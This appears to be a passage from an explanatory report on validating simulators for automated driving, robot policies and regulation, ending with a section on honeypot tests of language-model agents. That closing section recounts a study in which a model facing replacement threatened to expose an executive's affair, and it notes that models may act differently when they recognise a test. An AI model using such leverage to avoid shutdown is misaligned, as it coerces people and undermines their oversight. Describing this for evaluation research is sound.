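Testers need to evaluate the system on scenarios held out from training, preferably in a separate simulator. Small variations on a training scene do not count as new scenarios, so Theocharous and colleagues kept all versions of the same street together in either the training data or the test data. Developers also shouldn't use the final test to choose between versions of a policy, because the chosen version may have scored well partly through luck on those scenarios. Even a separate simulator can share an error with the training simulator. If both model braking as if the road were always dry, a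 policy that follows other cars too closely in the rain will pass in both.

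## How well do simulated results predict behaviour in the world?

A second simulator can expose some of the first one's errors, but only a comparison with the real world shows how far to trust either. That comparison is slow and expensive because someone has to set up the same situation in simulation and in the real world, then run a physical machine through the real version.

A simulation result can be wrong in two ways. In a false pass, the system meets the requirement in simulation but breaks it in the corresponding real situation. In a false alarm, the system fails in simulation but would have met the requirement in reality. Engineers then look for a fault that doesn't exist. False passes are usually worse, because the system goes into service with a real fault.

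Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* and noted that stricter acceptance criteria may reduce false passes but also cause more false alarms. In the earlier pedestrian example, a team that distrusts its simulator might require a simulated gap of 2 m to be confident of 1 m on the road. The run in which the car stopped 1.67 m short would then fail, even if the real car would have stopped in the same place.

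### How simulations depart from reality

The table gives the more likely error for each kind of departure from reality. These are tendencies, because a simulator can be easier or harder than the real world in almost any respect.

| Departure | Example | More likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor images | No glare, no dirt on the lens | False pass, or a false alarm if the images look odd to the system |
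| Vehicle or robot dynamics | Brakes that respond at once | False pass if the model is too favourable |
| Reactions of other actors | Drivers who always make room | False pass, or a false alarm if they cannot react at all |
| Frequency of situations | Too little rain | A failure rate that is too low |
| Missing situations | No driverless car coming the other way | False pass only |
| Runs that differ when repeated | A pass by luck | Either |

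Simulated images are usually cleaner than real ones, which makes a pedestrian easier to detect. But a network trained on real images may misread a rendered pedestrian that it would have recognised on the street, and then the simulated crash is a false alarm. Many tests leave images out and give the software exact positions, as in the tests of Autoware and GIGAFLOW described earlier. Such a test can't reveal a detection failure, so its errors about detection are all false passes. The same applies to the car's estimate of its own position, which simulators often supply exactly. None of the 235 studies focused mainly on that part of the gap.

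Small errors in simulated dynamics matter most when a result is close to the pass limit. If the pedestrian steps out at 15 m and the real brakes respond 0.1 s later than the simulated ones, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers another metre before it slows. It then stops 0.67 m from the pedestrian instead of 1.67 m, and the pass becomes a failure. At 30 m the same delay would not change the verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues make a similar point about images, which can become more realistic without changing how the car drives. How closely a simulation resembles reality is therefore poor evidence of whether its verdict is right.

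Unrealistic simulated road users can make a driving policy look safer or more dangerous than it is. A policy that merges too aggressively passes if simulated drivers always brake for it. If they replay a recording instead, they can't brake in response to the car, and a reasonable policy gets hit from behind.

A simulator can predict the outcome of every individual run correctly and still give a badly distorted failure rate if its mix of situations differs from the real world's. Suppose a car fails in one in ten wet scenarios and one in a thousand dry ones. If it rains in 5% of simulated scenarios, the estimated failure rate is 0.6%. If it rains in 20% of real ones, the true rate is 2.1%.

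Repeated runs of the same test can also end differently. If a car fails a scenario one time in five, both in a perfect simulator and on the road, a single simulated run and a single real run will disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Lambertenghi and colleagues treat this variation as separate from the reality gap, although it can easily be mistaken for that gap.

Predicting real-world behaviour from simulated results assumes that the system follows the same policy in both settings. A language model that recognises a simulation may follow a different policy, which is the subject of a later section.

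### A pedestrian crossing, simulated and real

Fremont and colleagues made an early direct comparison between simulation and a real test track. Their car ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, and turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated partway and walked on. The team built a detailed digital copy of the test site in California, then varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before stopping, and how long the pause lasted.

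About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests broke the requirement to stay more than 2.5 m away. The team picked seven tests and repeated them on the track with a real car and a dummy on a motorised platform:

| Result in simulation | Tests | Track runs | Runs that broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2 | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Passed, but close to failing cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Passed, well away from failing cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

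The simulator was useful for choosing which tests to run on the track. If real failures were about as rare as simulated ones, eight randomly chosen runs would have had an 85% chance of showing no failures. Choosing well matters because eight people need half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs.

Simulation was much less useful for predicting a particular run. In one test that passed in simulation, the smallest simulated distance was 5.85 m. On the track, the car's closest approach was 1.94 m in one run, and 6.36 m and 5.73 m in the other two. The simulated distance was close to the typical result but did not capture the variation between runs. In another test, with a simulated distance of 4.78 m, five track runs gave distances from 3.4 m to 14.4 m. Part of this spread came from the experimental setup, in which a person started the dummy by hand when a timer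 ran out.

To separate such errors from the simulator's own, the team simulated each of four track runs again, five times, using the timings measured in that run. They measured how far apart two paths were by the largest difference in place or time. On average, the simulated paths were 1.5 to 5.3 times as far from the real path as from each other. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulation was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

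They also looked for the cause of each of the six failures on the track. Before the collision, the software had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four other runs it switched between giving way and trying to pass first, and in one it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. The test that led to the collision had also failed in simulation, where the car came within 2.23 m of the pedestrian, but a test can fail for different reasons in simulation and on the track. An engineer who fixed only the simulated fault might have left the detection failure in place.

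With so few runs, the percentages are very uncertain. Five failures in eight runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 24% to 91%. One failure in 15 is compatible with a false-pass rate of up to 32%. These ranges are too narrow if repeats of the same test tend to give the same result.

Even a low false-pass rate can hide many failures, because most simulated tests pass. Suppose 20 of 1,000 simulated tests fail, and 62.5% of those failures are real, as on the track. The simulator has found 12 or 13 real failures. If 1% of the 980 passes are false, they hide about ten more. Fifteen runs are too few to reliably detect a false-pass rate of 1%.

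### A model car and its digital copy

Small vehicles make many more comparisons affordable. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11 m indoor track, along with a simulator that reproduced the car, its camera and the track. They trained three neural networks to keep the car in its lane, each once on images from the real track and once on simulated images.

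In ordinary driving, the steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the simulator and the real car, but the real car followed a less smooth path, with sharper corrections. Comparing only the steering commands, as an open-loop test does, would have made the simulator look accurate. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the paths differed because real images are noisier and because a real car takes time to respond to a command, a delay their simulator left out.

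They then made the task harder by altering the camera images during the drive. Some alterations were general corruptions, such as blur, noise or artificial fog. Others were adversarial patterns computed to make a network steer the wrong way. Each configuration ran for one lap in each setting, 642 laps in all, and received a severity score based on how badly and how early the car left the track.

| Alteration | Configurations | Same severity | Worse in reality | Worse in simulation |
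|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 285 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| Adversarial pattern | 36 | 56% | 0% | 44% |

The simulator mostly underestimated how often corrupted images would make the car fail. The car left the track and could not recover in 152 of the 285 simulated laps and 191 of the real ones. Nearly all of the difference came from two groups of corruptions. Blur caused this failure in 36 of 75 simulated laps and 57 real ones, and changes in brightness, contrast or colour saturation caused it in 21 of 45 simulated laps and 36 real ones. With added noise the totals were almost equal, at 39 and 41 of 60, so a single figure for the simulator's accuracy would hide how much it varied with the type of corruption.

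The adversarial patterns had the opposite result, causing more failures in simulation than in reality. Stocco and colleagues think that natural variation in real images disrupts patterns that work well on clean simulated ones. They conclude that developers can test such attacks in simulation alone. In this experiment, testing only in simulation would have been cautious, since no attack was worse in reality, but it would have produced many false alarms. One network failed in 8 of 12 simulated attacks and in none of the real ones.

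The real car failed in 25 of the 86 configurations in which the simulated car completed the lap without leaving the track. The team found that the network's uncertainty in simulation helped predict these failures. They measured uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and recording how much its steering predictions varied. Of the 42 simulated passes with high uncertainty, 21 failed in reality, compared with four of the other 44. A developer with time for only half of the physical tests could therefore have found 21 of the 25 failures by starting with the high-uncertainty configurations.

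The study has other limits besides using one small car on one track. Software added the fog and blur to the images, so the study did not test a camera in real fog. The networks in the two settings were trained on different images, which may explain some of the difference between the settings. Each configuration was run for one lap, so an unknown share of the disagreements is ordinary variation between runs.

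### What later studies have measured

Research on the gap has since grown considerably, but most of it is about making simulation more realistic. Of the 235 studies reviewed by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 propose a way to reduce the gap and 56 only measure it. Sixteen have no substantive evaluation.

The more serious weakness is that few studies measure safety outcomes. In the review, 107 studies compare sensor data or what the system perceives, and 96 compare behaviour such as speed or path. Only 34 report safety outcomes, mostly collisions, and just eight report how often the system passed or how often a human had to take over. Three studies cover sensors, behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes together. There is therefore far more evidence on whether simulated images resemble real ones than on how often a simulated test gives the wrong result.

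Lambertenghi and colleagues call for running the same tests in simulation and physically, then counting how often each of the four combinations of pass and fail occurs. They want routine scenarios reported separately from those near the limit, because a simulator that is right about 99 easy cases may still be useless for the hard one. Regulators who accept simulated evidence also ask for comparisons with physical tests, which the next section covers. Outsiders can seldom check the existing comparisons, because 80% of the studies report no public code, data or other material.

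Using several simulators doesn't remove the need for physical runs. Some researchers search for failures that appear in more than one simulator, reasoning that these are less likely to be quirks of one program. This may well reduce false alarms, but the reported benefits don't establish that simulators that agree with each other also match reality.

Paired simulated and real runs may also no longer apply after a developer retrains the driving system or replaces a sensor model, much as test miles driven with old software may not apply to new software. Fremont and colleagues' results, for example, concern a version of Apollo from January 2019.

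How accurate a simulator has to be depends on its use. A simulator used to find faults is accurate enough if a fair share of the failures it produces would also happen in the world, since engineers can check each one. A simulator used to choose between two versions of a policy must rank them correctly. Estimating risk requires an accurate failure rate, or one whose error is known. Most recent work on robots concerns choosing between policies.

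### Robot policies in generated video

Robot arms are convenient for comparing simulated results with real ones, because a robot can try to put grapes into a box hundreds of times without much danger. Conventional simulators handle these tasks poorly, since someone has to model every object and its contact with the gripper. World models avoid that work by generating video of what the robot's cameras would show.

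Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, used a version of Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, that had been further trained on robot recordings. The model takes the current images from four cameras and the robot's planned movements, and generates the images that would follow. The policy then chooses its next movements based on the generated images, so the test is closed-loop. The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second episode succeeded. The team compared the simulated results from this and the other experiments with more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

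The simulated results ranked the eight versions in nearly the right order, and simulated success rates rose roughly linearly with real ones, but were lower. The simulation model has trouble with contact, especially with small objects, and sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere.

The team also edited the starting images to create unfamiliar situations, then rebuilt those situations with real objects. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that soft toys placed nearby would lower the success rate least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The videos also suggested that many of the failures with unfamiliar objects happened because the robot reached for a familiar object instead. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, it reached for a banana, which had appeared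 in its training data.

Such a simulator could help most with safety tests, since no one has to risk a real hand to find out whether a robot will hit it. The team generated table-top scenes with instructions, and used a language model to keep only those with a hazard that depended on both the picture and the instruction. In one, a person's hand was close to a red block, the robot was told to grab the block quickly, and the simulated gripper touched the hand. In another, the robot closed a laptop while a pair of scissors lay on the keyboard.

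Choromanski and colleagues re-created these scenes with props and saw the same unsafe behaviour in the real robot, which shows that the method can find real faults. They do not report how many scenes they tried and failed to reproduce, so it is unclear how often a fault found this way is real. They also do not report how many unsafe acts the simulator missed, which would require real tests of scenes that looked safe in the video.

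*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated scores with the public ranking from RoboArena, a benchmark in which robots at different sites test the same policies. The team took the starting images from RoboArena episodes and let eight policies act in a world model for 30 seconds at a time, producing 4,186 videos. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, scored each video from 0 to 5 for how far the task had progressed.

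The average scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The rank orders had a correlation of 0.970, which is about what swapping one pair of neighbours in a list of eight would produce. The whole evaluation took 100 hours of computing on one type of high-end graphics processor.

The scoring rule contributed to this result. If the robot picks up the right object and the object then vanishes from the video, pass-or-fail scoring counts a failure that the policy did not cause. Jeon and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to look for such faults in the view from the robot's wrist and to give credit for progress made before them. With pass-or-fail scoring, the rank correlation fell to 0.922. Partial credit improves the ranking but makes the score less suitable for a safety requirement, because a score of 3.5 does not show how often the robot fails.

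The team also placed the robot in generated scenes such as a spacecraft, an operating room and a disaster site. The scores had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard, and the team takes this as a sign that the method could help evaluate policies before deployment in such places. This is weak support, because the leaderboard comes from ordinary settings and no real robot worked in a spacecraft. The result shows only that the new surroundings hardly changed the simulated ranking of policies. If such surroundings changed the ranking in reality, a high correlation with the old leaderboard would suggest that the simulation was wrong.

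World models are also trained on few failures because, as *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, robot recordings consist mostly of successful attempts. A model trained on them may not correctly predict what happens when a gripper closes too early, and might show the object in the gripper anyway. That would cause false passes, although the Veo experiment underestimated success overall.

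Tu and colleagues train a video model to simulate failures by altering successful robot movements, for example by changing when the gripper closes. The model generates a video of each altered movement and receives a reward if the robot in the video follows that movement and the physics looks plausible. No recordings exist of what would really have happened, so the training can teach the model to produce believable failures but does not establish that a real robot would fail in the same way.

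### Ranking against failure rates

A correlation of 0.989 sounds like 98.9% accuracy, but it measures something else. It shows how closely the simulated and real results follow a straight line, and the line can have any upward slope and start at any height. Suppose three policies have the real failure rates below, and two simulators estimate them:

| Policy | Real failure rate | Simulator A | Simulator B |
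|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Failure rates in both simulators correlate perfectly with real failure rates, but simulator A halves every rate and simulator B adds ten percentage points. If the requirement permits a failure rate of 3%, only policy 1 meets it in reality. Policy 2 would also pass in simulator A, a false pass, and all three policies would fail in simulator B.

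Developers can correct such an error by measuring a few policies in both settings, fitting the line and using it to convert the simulated rate of the next policy. This works as long as the next policy resembles the earlier ones. A policy trained in the same simulator may have learned to exploit its errors, as the cars in the previous section did when they took impossible bends, in which case its simulated score will be too good by an unknown amount.

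High correlations are also easier to obtain when the policies differ widely. In the Veo experiment, every policy did badly with unfamiliar objects, and the model was less able to distinguish between the policies. Developers often face the same difficulty when they compare successive versions of a policy, which may differ by a single percentage point.

Finally, ranking robots by average success gives every failure the same weight. A robot that drops one grape in ten ranks below a robot that drops one in twenty but occasionally hits someone's hand. A simulator could reproduce this ranking perfectly and still not show which robot is safer.

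### Correcting simulation with a few real trials

A small number of real trials can make a biased simulator usable for estimating a failure rate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. The tester runs many simulations, repeats a random selection of them in reality, and compares the paired results to estimate the simulator's average error.

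Suppose a robot fails in 8% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester also carries out 100 paired trials, in which reality fails 12 times and simulation 8 times:

| | Simulation fails | Simulation passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reality fails | 7 | 5 |
| Reality passes | 1 | 87 |

The corrected failure rate is the simulated rate plus the average difference within the pairs:

0.08 + (12 − 8) / 100 = 0.12

The 100 real trials alone also give 12%, because simulation happened to fail at the same rate in the pairs as in the 10,000 runs. What the tester gains is precision. The difference is +1 in five pairs, −1 in one pair and 0 in the other 94, so its variance is 0.06 − 0.04² = 0.0584. Adding the small uncertainty of the 10,000 simulated runs gives a standard error of

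√(0.0584 / 100 + 0.08 × 0.92 / 10,000) = 0.0243

At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 1.96 times this standard error, or about 4.8 percentage points. With the 100 real trials alone, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 100) = 0.0325 and the margin is 6.4 points. The tester would need about 179 real trials to reach 4.8 points without simulation.

The margin shrinks because the seven failures that simulation predicted correctly cancel out, so only the six disagreements add uncertainty. If the simulated failures were unrelated to the real ones, there would be many more disagreements and the margin would grow to about 8.3 points, so the tester would do better to ignore the simulator.

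Running more simulations hardly helps after a certain point. Increasing the number of simulated runs from 10,000 to a million reduces the margin only from 4.77 to 4.74 points, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 pairs.

The gains in practice have been smaller. Badithela and colleagues took a robot arm that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate and tested it on the same task with about 120 other objects. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 and used a stricter calculation that is valid even for small samples. With 60 paired objects and 700 additional simulated ones, the width of the interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16, which is equivalent to needing about a quarter fewer real trials. The correlation between paired scores was 0.72.

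For a second policy, the benefit depended on one difficult starting position. With objects in any of four starting positions, the paired scores had a correlation of 0.59 and the method saved about a fifth of the real trials. When the team left out the position that was difficult both in simulation and in reality, the correlation and the saving both dropped to about zero. The simulation distinguished hard positions from easy ones but did not predict which objects the robot would drop in the easy ones. Testers should therefore check the agreement on a few pairs before running thousands of simulations.

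The calculation also assumes that both the pairs and the simulated runs are random samples of the situations the system will meet in deployment. Suppose the 100 paired trials in the example all took place in dry weather, where the system fails four percentage points more often in reality than in simulation, and the difference in rain is 30 points. If it rains in a fifth of real situations, the correct adjustment is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 30 = 9.2 points, and the true failure rate is 17.2%. The tester would report 12% plus or minus 4.8 points, a range that excludes the true rate, and could not detect the error from the data.

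Paired trials are harder to use for rare failures. If a system almost never fails, 100 pairs will probably contain no disagreement, and the formula above gives a correction of zero with almost no margin of error. That margin is too small, because by the same arithmetic as for death-free test miles, 100 pairs without a disagreement are still compatible with a simulator that misses a real failure in 3% of runs. To show at 95% confidence that the simulator misses a real failure in no more than one run in a million, a tester would need about three million paired runs without a missed failure. Paired trials can therefore correct the failure rate of a robot that drops one object in ten, but not the rate of fatal crashes in a simulated car.

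## What must a simulation show before regulators accept its results?

Paired trials cannot establish how often a simulated car would kill someone, so regulators do not approve a car on a simulated failure rate alone. They increasingly ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Simulation is one of several sources of evidence in that argument, and the manufacturer has to defend the simulator as well as its results.

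### The safety case

A safety case consists of claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. For a driverless shuttle that passes rows of parked vehicles, part of it might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The shuttle injures pedestrians no more often than a competent and careful driver would |
| Argument | The simulated scenarios cover the ways people step out, the shuttle rarely hits anyone in them, and the simulator matches the test track closely enough for this to hold on the road |
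| Evidence | The scenario list and its coverage, the simulated runs, paired runs on the track, and records from road trials |

The simulated runs support the claim about the shuttle only if other evidence supports the simulator's accuracy. Under guidance from the University of York, a simulator must be validated before its results can be given much weight or justify less real-world testing. According to the guidance, simulation is better at showing that a system copes with known causes of trouble than with unknown ones, and some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

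The manufacturer writes the safety case and selects the evidence, so it matters who checks it. An assessor has to find out whether the manufacturer had a sound procedure for tasks such as choosing scenarios, and whether its engineers followed it. In comments to the US road-safety agency NHTSA about the UN rules, Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without independent assessment safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The risk is greatest in countries like the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly acts once they are on the road.

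### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, draft UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both cover systems that do all the driving within an operational design domain, including those that sometimes hand control back to a person.

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation share a technical foundation but differ in legal force. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the EU. These countries recognise each other's approvals. A Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether and how to put it into national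 law.

Regulation 185 will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. The United Nations (2026) opened the six-month objection period with a legal notice on 30 July, although UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that the regulation would take effect in about a month. It will not bind a country that has objected. WP.29 may not adopt the official guidance on interpreting the rules until March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the first assessors may have to work from a draft.

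**The required level of safety.** The system must be free from unreasonable risk and "perform at least at the level of a competent and careful human ...", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The rules don't specify how to measure this. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lets manufacturers use a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour in other ways, or combine approaches. Manufacturers must explain their choice, but no approach has priority.

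Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. This seems right, because in the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, the verdict on about a quarter of collisions depended on the choice of reference driver. Two manufacturers with identical cars could therefore reach different conclusions and both claim compliance.

Manufacturers have to combine virtual, track and road tests. According to the paragraphs of the regulation quoted in Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, the manufacturer must document how it finds, generates and selects scenarios, including ordinary driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. It must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage", where ODD means operational design domain. Assessors consider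 the coverage of the three kinds of test together, so track tests can fill a gap in the simulation. The tests must also include conditions at and beyond the edge of the domain, such as fog that thickens until the shuttle has to stop.

Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, concludes that under the regulation "miles driven is not evidence". That overstates the case, because real-world testing is one of the three sources that assessors combine. The quoted paragraphs also let the manufacturer choose the coverage metric and the target. As the earlier example of approach angles and distances showed, 100% coverage can mean little if testers count each parameter separately. An assessor therefore needs to examine the metric before giving the percentage any weight.

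The manufacturer must show that its simulation toolchain (the simulator and the software around it) is credible and that the manufacturer understands its limits. Under the draft Global Technical Regulation, authorities assess whether the test environments are suitable and may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). An amendment proposed in June 2026 would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each toolchain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

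Assessors can also run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. The European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal for the guidance, would allow these tests to be virtual if they are within the toolchain's capability. But if the assessor uses the manufacturer's simulator, any error in it will affect both sets of results, so their agreement will prove very little.

After release, manufacturers must notify the authorities promptly of critical events and report regularly on broader trends. Vehicles must record safety-relevant data. Monitoring can reveal a wrong assumption in the safety case even when the simulator computes every run correctly. Suppose the safety case assumes that a pedestrian steps out in front of a shuttle once every 10,000 miles, but the fleet records this once every 2,000 miles. The risk from this scenario is then five times as high as the manufacturer estimated.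 Regulators need the distance driven to calculate such rates, so Consumer Reports wants crash reports to include the miles travelled with the system in control.

Serious crashes are too rare to give much early warning, so regulators are also looking at near misses. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises research that the European Commission presented in October, which used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means that, for a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, the measure rates the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time. Such a measure can help engineers choose which events to examine, but no one has shown that a fleet with fewer close approaches will also cause fewer deaths.

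The rules have known gaps. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper that found requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. Japan has proposed considering specific requirements for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision-making, because engineers find it hard to reproduce these systems' behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has presented a plan to audit how companies manage their AI development, so that each model update would not need a new approval. This would suit software that changes every few weeks, but regulators would rely more on the company's procedures when old test results may no longer apply.

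### Qualifying the simulator

The UN rules require a credible simulator, and ISO/PAS 34506 sets out a common way to assess one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) published it on 7 October as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It covers virtual test environments for automated driving, in both open-loop and closed-loop tests. It does not cover the validation of individual sensor or vehicle models, or the performance of the driving system.

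Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* describes qualification at three levels: the simulator's performance, its development process, and how testers use it. Qualification can support an application under Regulation 185 but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

Suppose the shuttle's manufacturer submits 10,000 simulated runs in which pedestrians step out, at speeds up to 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and on both dry and wet roads. An assessor might ask:

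| Level | Question | Answer that reveals a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | How closely do simulated stopping distances match those on the track? | They match within 0.3 m at 5 m/s, but differ by 3 m at 14 m/s |
| Development process | Who checks changes to the simulator, and do they repeat the track comparison? | An engineer changed the brake settings after the comparison, and nobody repeated it |
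| Use | Did the team validate the simulator for the conditions in these runs? | It did so only on dry roads, but 3,000 of the runs are on wet ones |

The problem with use can be serious even if the simulator is perfect on dry roads. Suppose it applies dry-road braking of 6 m/s² to every run, while the wet road allows only 4 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.5 s, the simulated shuttle stops from 14 m/s in

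14 × 0.5 + 14² / (2 × 6) = 23.3 m

The real car needs 31.5 m to stop. If it must leave a gap of 1 m, the simulation wrongly passes every wet-road run at that speed in which a pedestrian steps out between 24.3 m and 32.5 m ahead.

Newer simulators may need additional checks. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving-software company that contributed to the document, told Highways News that he hopes it will develop to cover the latest simulation methods. For a world model, an assessor would also want to know how often the generated scene follows the car's actions. Oefinger and colleagues found this to be a weakness of two such models.

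### How the EU's rules compare

Regulation 2022/1426 has set the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Some of its numerical limits, such as the braking required when another vehicle cuts in, appeared before the regulation did.

| | EU Regulation 2022/1426, as adopted | Draft UN Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | Fully automated vehicles in predefined areas, on fixed routes or in automated parking | Vehicles that do all the driving within their operational design domain, including those that hand back control |
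| Comparison | A manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations | A competent and careful human driver |
| Main basis for approval | Numerical limits and tests, plus safety documentation | Safety management, a safety case and monitoring |
| Simulation | Criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains | Evidence that the virtual test environment is credible |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, amended in March 2026 | Open to objections |

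The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle. Some manually driven vehicles have drunk or tired drivers, so the UN's careful-driver standard should be stricter, at least if assessors measure both in the same way.

A more important difference is how much each set of rules specifies in advance. According to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN drafts rely less on strict test methods and pass-fail criteria than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. Fixed tests are easier to apply consistently, but manufacturers can tune a system to pass them. A safety case can address hazards that no regulator listed, but assessors need more expertise to judge it and may disagree.

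### Approval under uncertainty

*A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that the EU's approval process never resolves the uncertainty about how these vehicles will behave. The regulation limits where they may drive, tests the behaviour of the whole system instead of the mechanisms inside it, and relies on road testing and surveillance after release. In Eriksson's view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public subjects of a continuing experiment. The criticism applies at least as strongly to the UN rules, which depend even more on monitoring.

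Nobody can establish a self-driving vehicle's death rate before release, because test driving takes too long and simulation cannot yet replace it. But regulators can limit the harm while they learn by first allowing only a small fleet in easy conditions, and letting it expand only if the results are good.

Suppose a new car injures people at three times the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and regulators take 30 days to notice and restrict it. If each car drives 100 miles a day, the outcome depends heavily on the size of the fleet:

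| Fleet | Miles in 30 days | Expected injuries | Expected injuries with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cars | 300,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 cars | 30 million | 69 | 23 |

But a small fleet also produces evidence slowly. A hundred such cars would need 390 days to drive 3.9 million miles, the distance they must cover without an injury to show that their injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers. To show the same for deaths, they would need about 75 years to drive the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Regulators therefore have to rely on injuries, near misses and simulation to allow expansion long before they know the death rate.

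Eriksson is right, then, that approval does not resolve the main uncertainty, and staged deployment only makes the experiment smaller and easier to stop. Staged deployment is easier to defend if an independent authority can halt it and outsiders can see the data, but pedestrians, unlike passengers, still cannot choose whether to encounter a driverless car.

### Simulated offices

Neither the UN rules nor ISO/PAS 34506 covers the simulated workplaces where developers test language-model agents. Highways News reports that the ISO document's principles could extend to ships and aircraft, where the simulator also has to reproduce a physical machine and its surroundings. A simulated workplace would need different measurements, but an assessor could ask about the same three levels.

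For the refund agent, an assessor looking at performance would ask whether it makes the same decisions with simulated customers as with real ones. Developers could check this by rebuilding a sample of past cases in the simulator and comparing the agent's decisions with those it made at the time. On the development process, the assessor might ask whether anyone repeated that comparison after replacing the language model that plays the customers. On use, the assessor would ask whether the results support the developers' claim. If the developers validated the simulator only on routine refunds of about $40, a good result is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a fraudster who asks for $40,000.

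## How are language-model agents tested in simulated workplaces?

Testers learn little from routine refunds about what an agent would do if it could reach its goal only by breaking a rule. To find out, they build honeypot scenarios, simulated situations in which the agent appears to have a chance to reach its goal by wrongdoing. Suppose the refund agent's manager wants the backlog cleared by Friday, and the software lets the agent tick a box saying it has checked a customer's identity. Real checks take days, so the agent can meet the deadline only by ticking boxes for checks it hasn't made.

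Testers give the agent its role and goal as written instructions. They invent colleagues, customers and documents, and provide tools such as email or a payments system. A tool's replies may follow a fixed script, come from real software, or come from another language model that writes them during the run. The scenario also contains a possible wrongdoing, in this case the false tick. Afterwards, a person, a program or a language model judges the record of the run.

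### One run, step by step

The best-known study of this kind is the one that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published in 2025. It examined what the company calls agentic misalignment, in which a model independently and intentionally chooses a harmful action. In the first demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 controlled a real computer with a simulated email program:

1. The instructions gave the model the name Alex, a job overseeing email at a fictional company, and the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness.
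2. While reading the company's email, the model learned that a system with a more global focus would replace it that afternoon. One executive was in charge of the change.
3. Another email thread revealed that this executive was having an affair.
4. The model listed five options with their advantages and drawbacks. They included accepting the shutdown, raising the matter professionally, and threatening to expose the affair.
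5. Seven minutes before the shutdown, it sent the executive a message hinting that it had information that could affect him personally.

Nobody had told the model to threaten anyone. In its written reasoning, it described the affair as leverage and noted that the message avoided an explicit threat.

### The 2025 results

Anthropic then tested 16 models from seven developers, running each 100 times in each version of the scenario. These models received the emails as text instead of working through a screen. Claude Sonnet 3.7, aided by a simple text search, classified the results.

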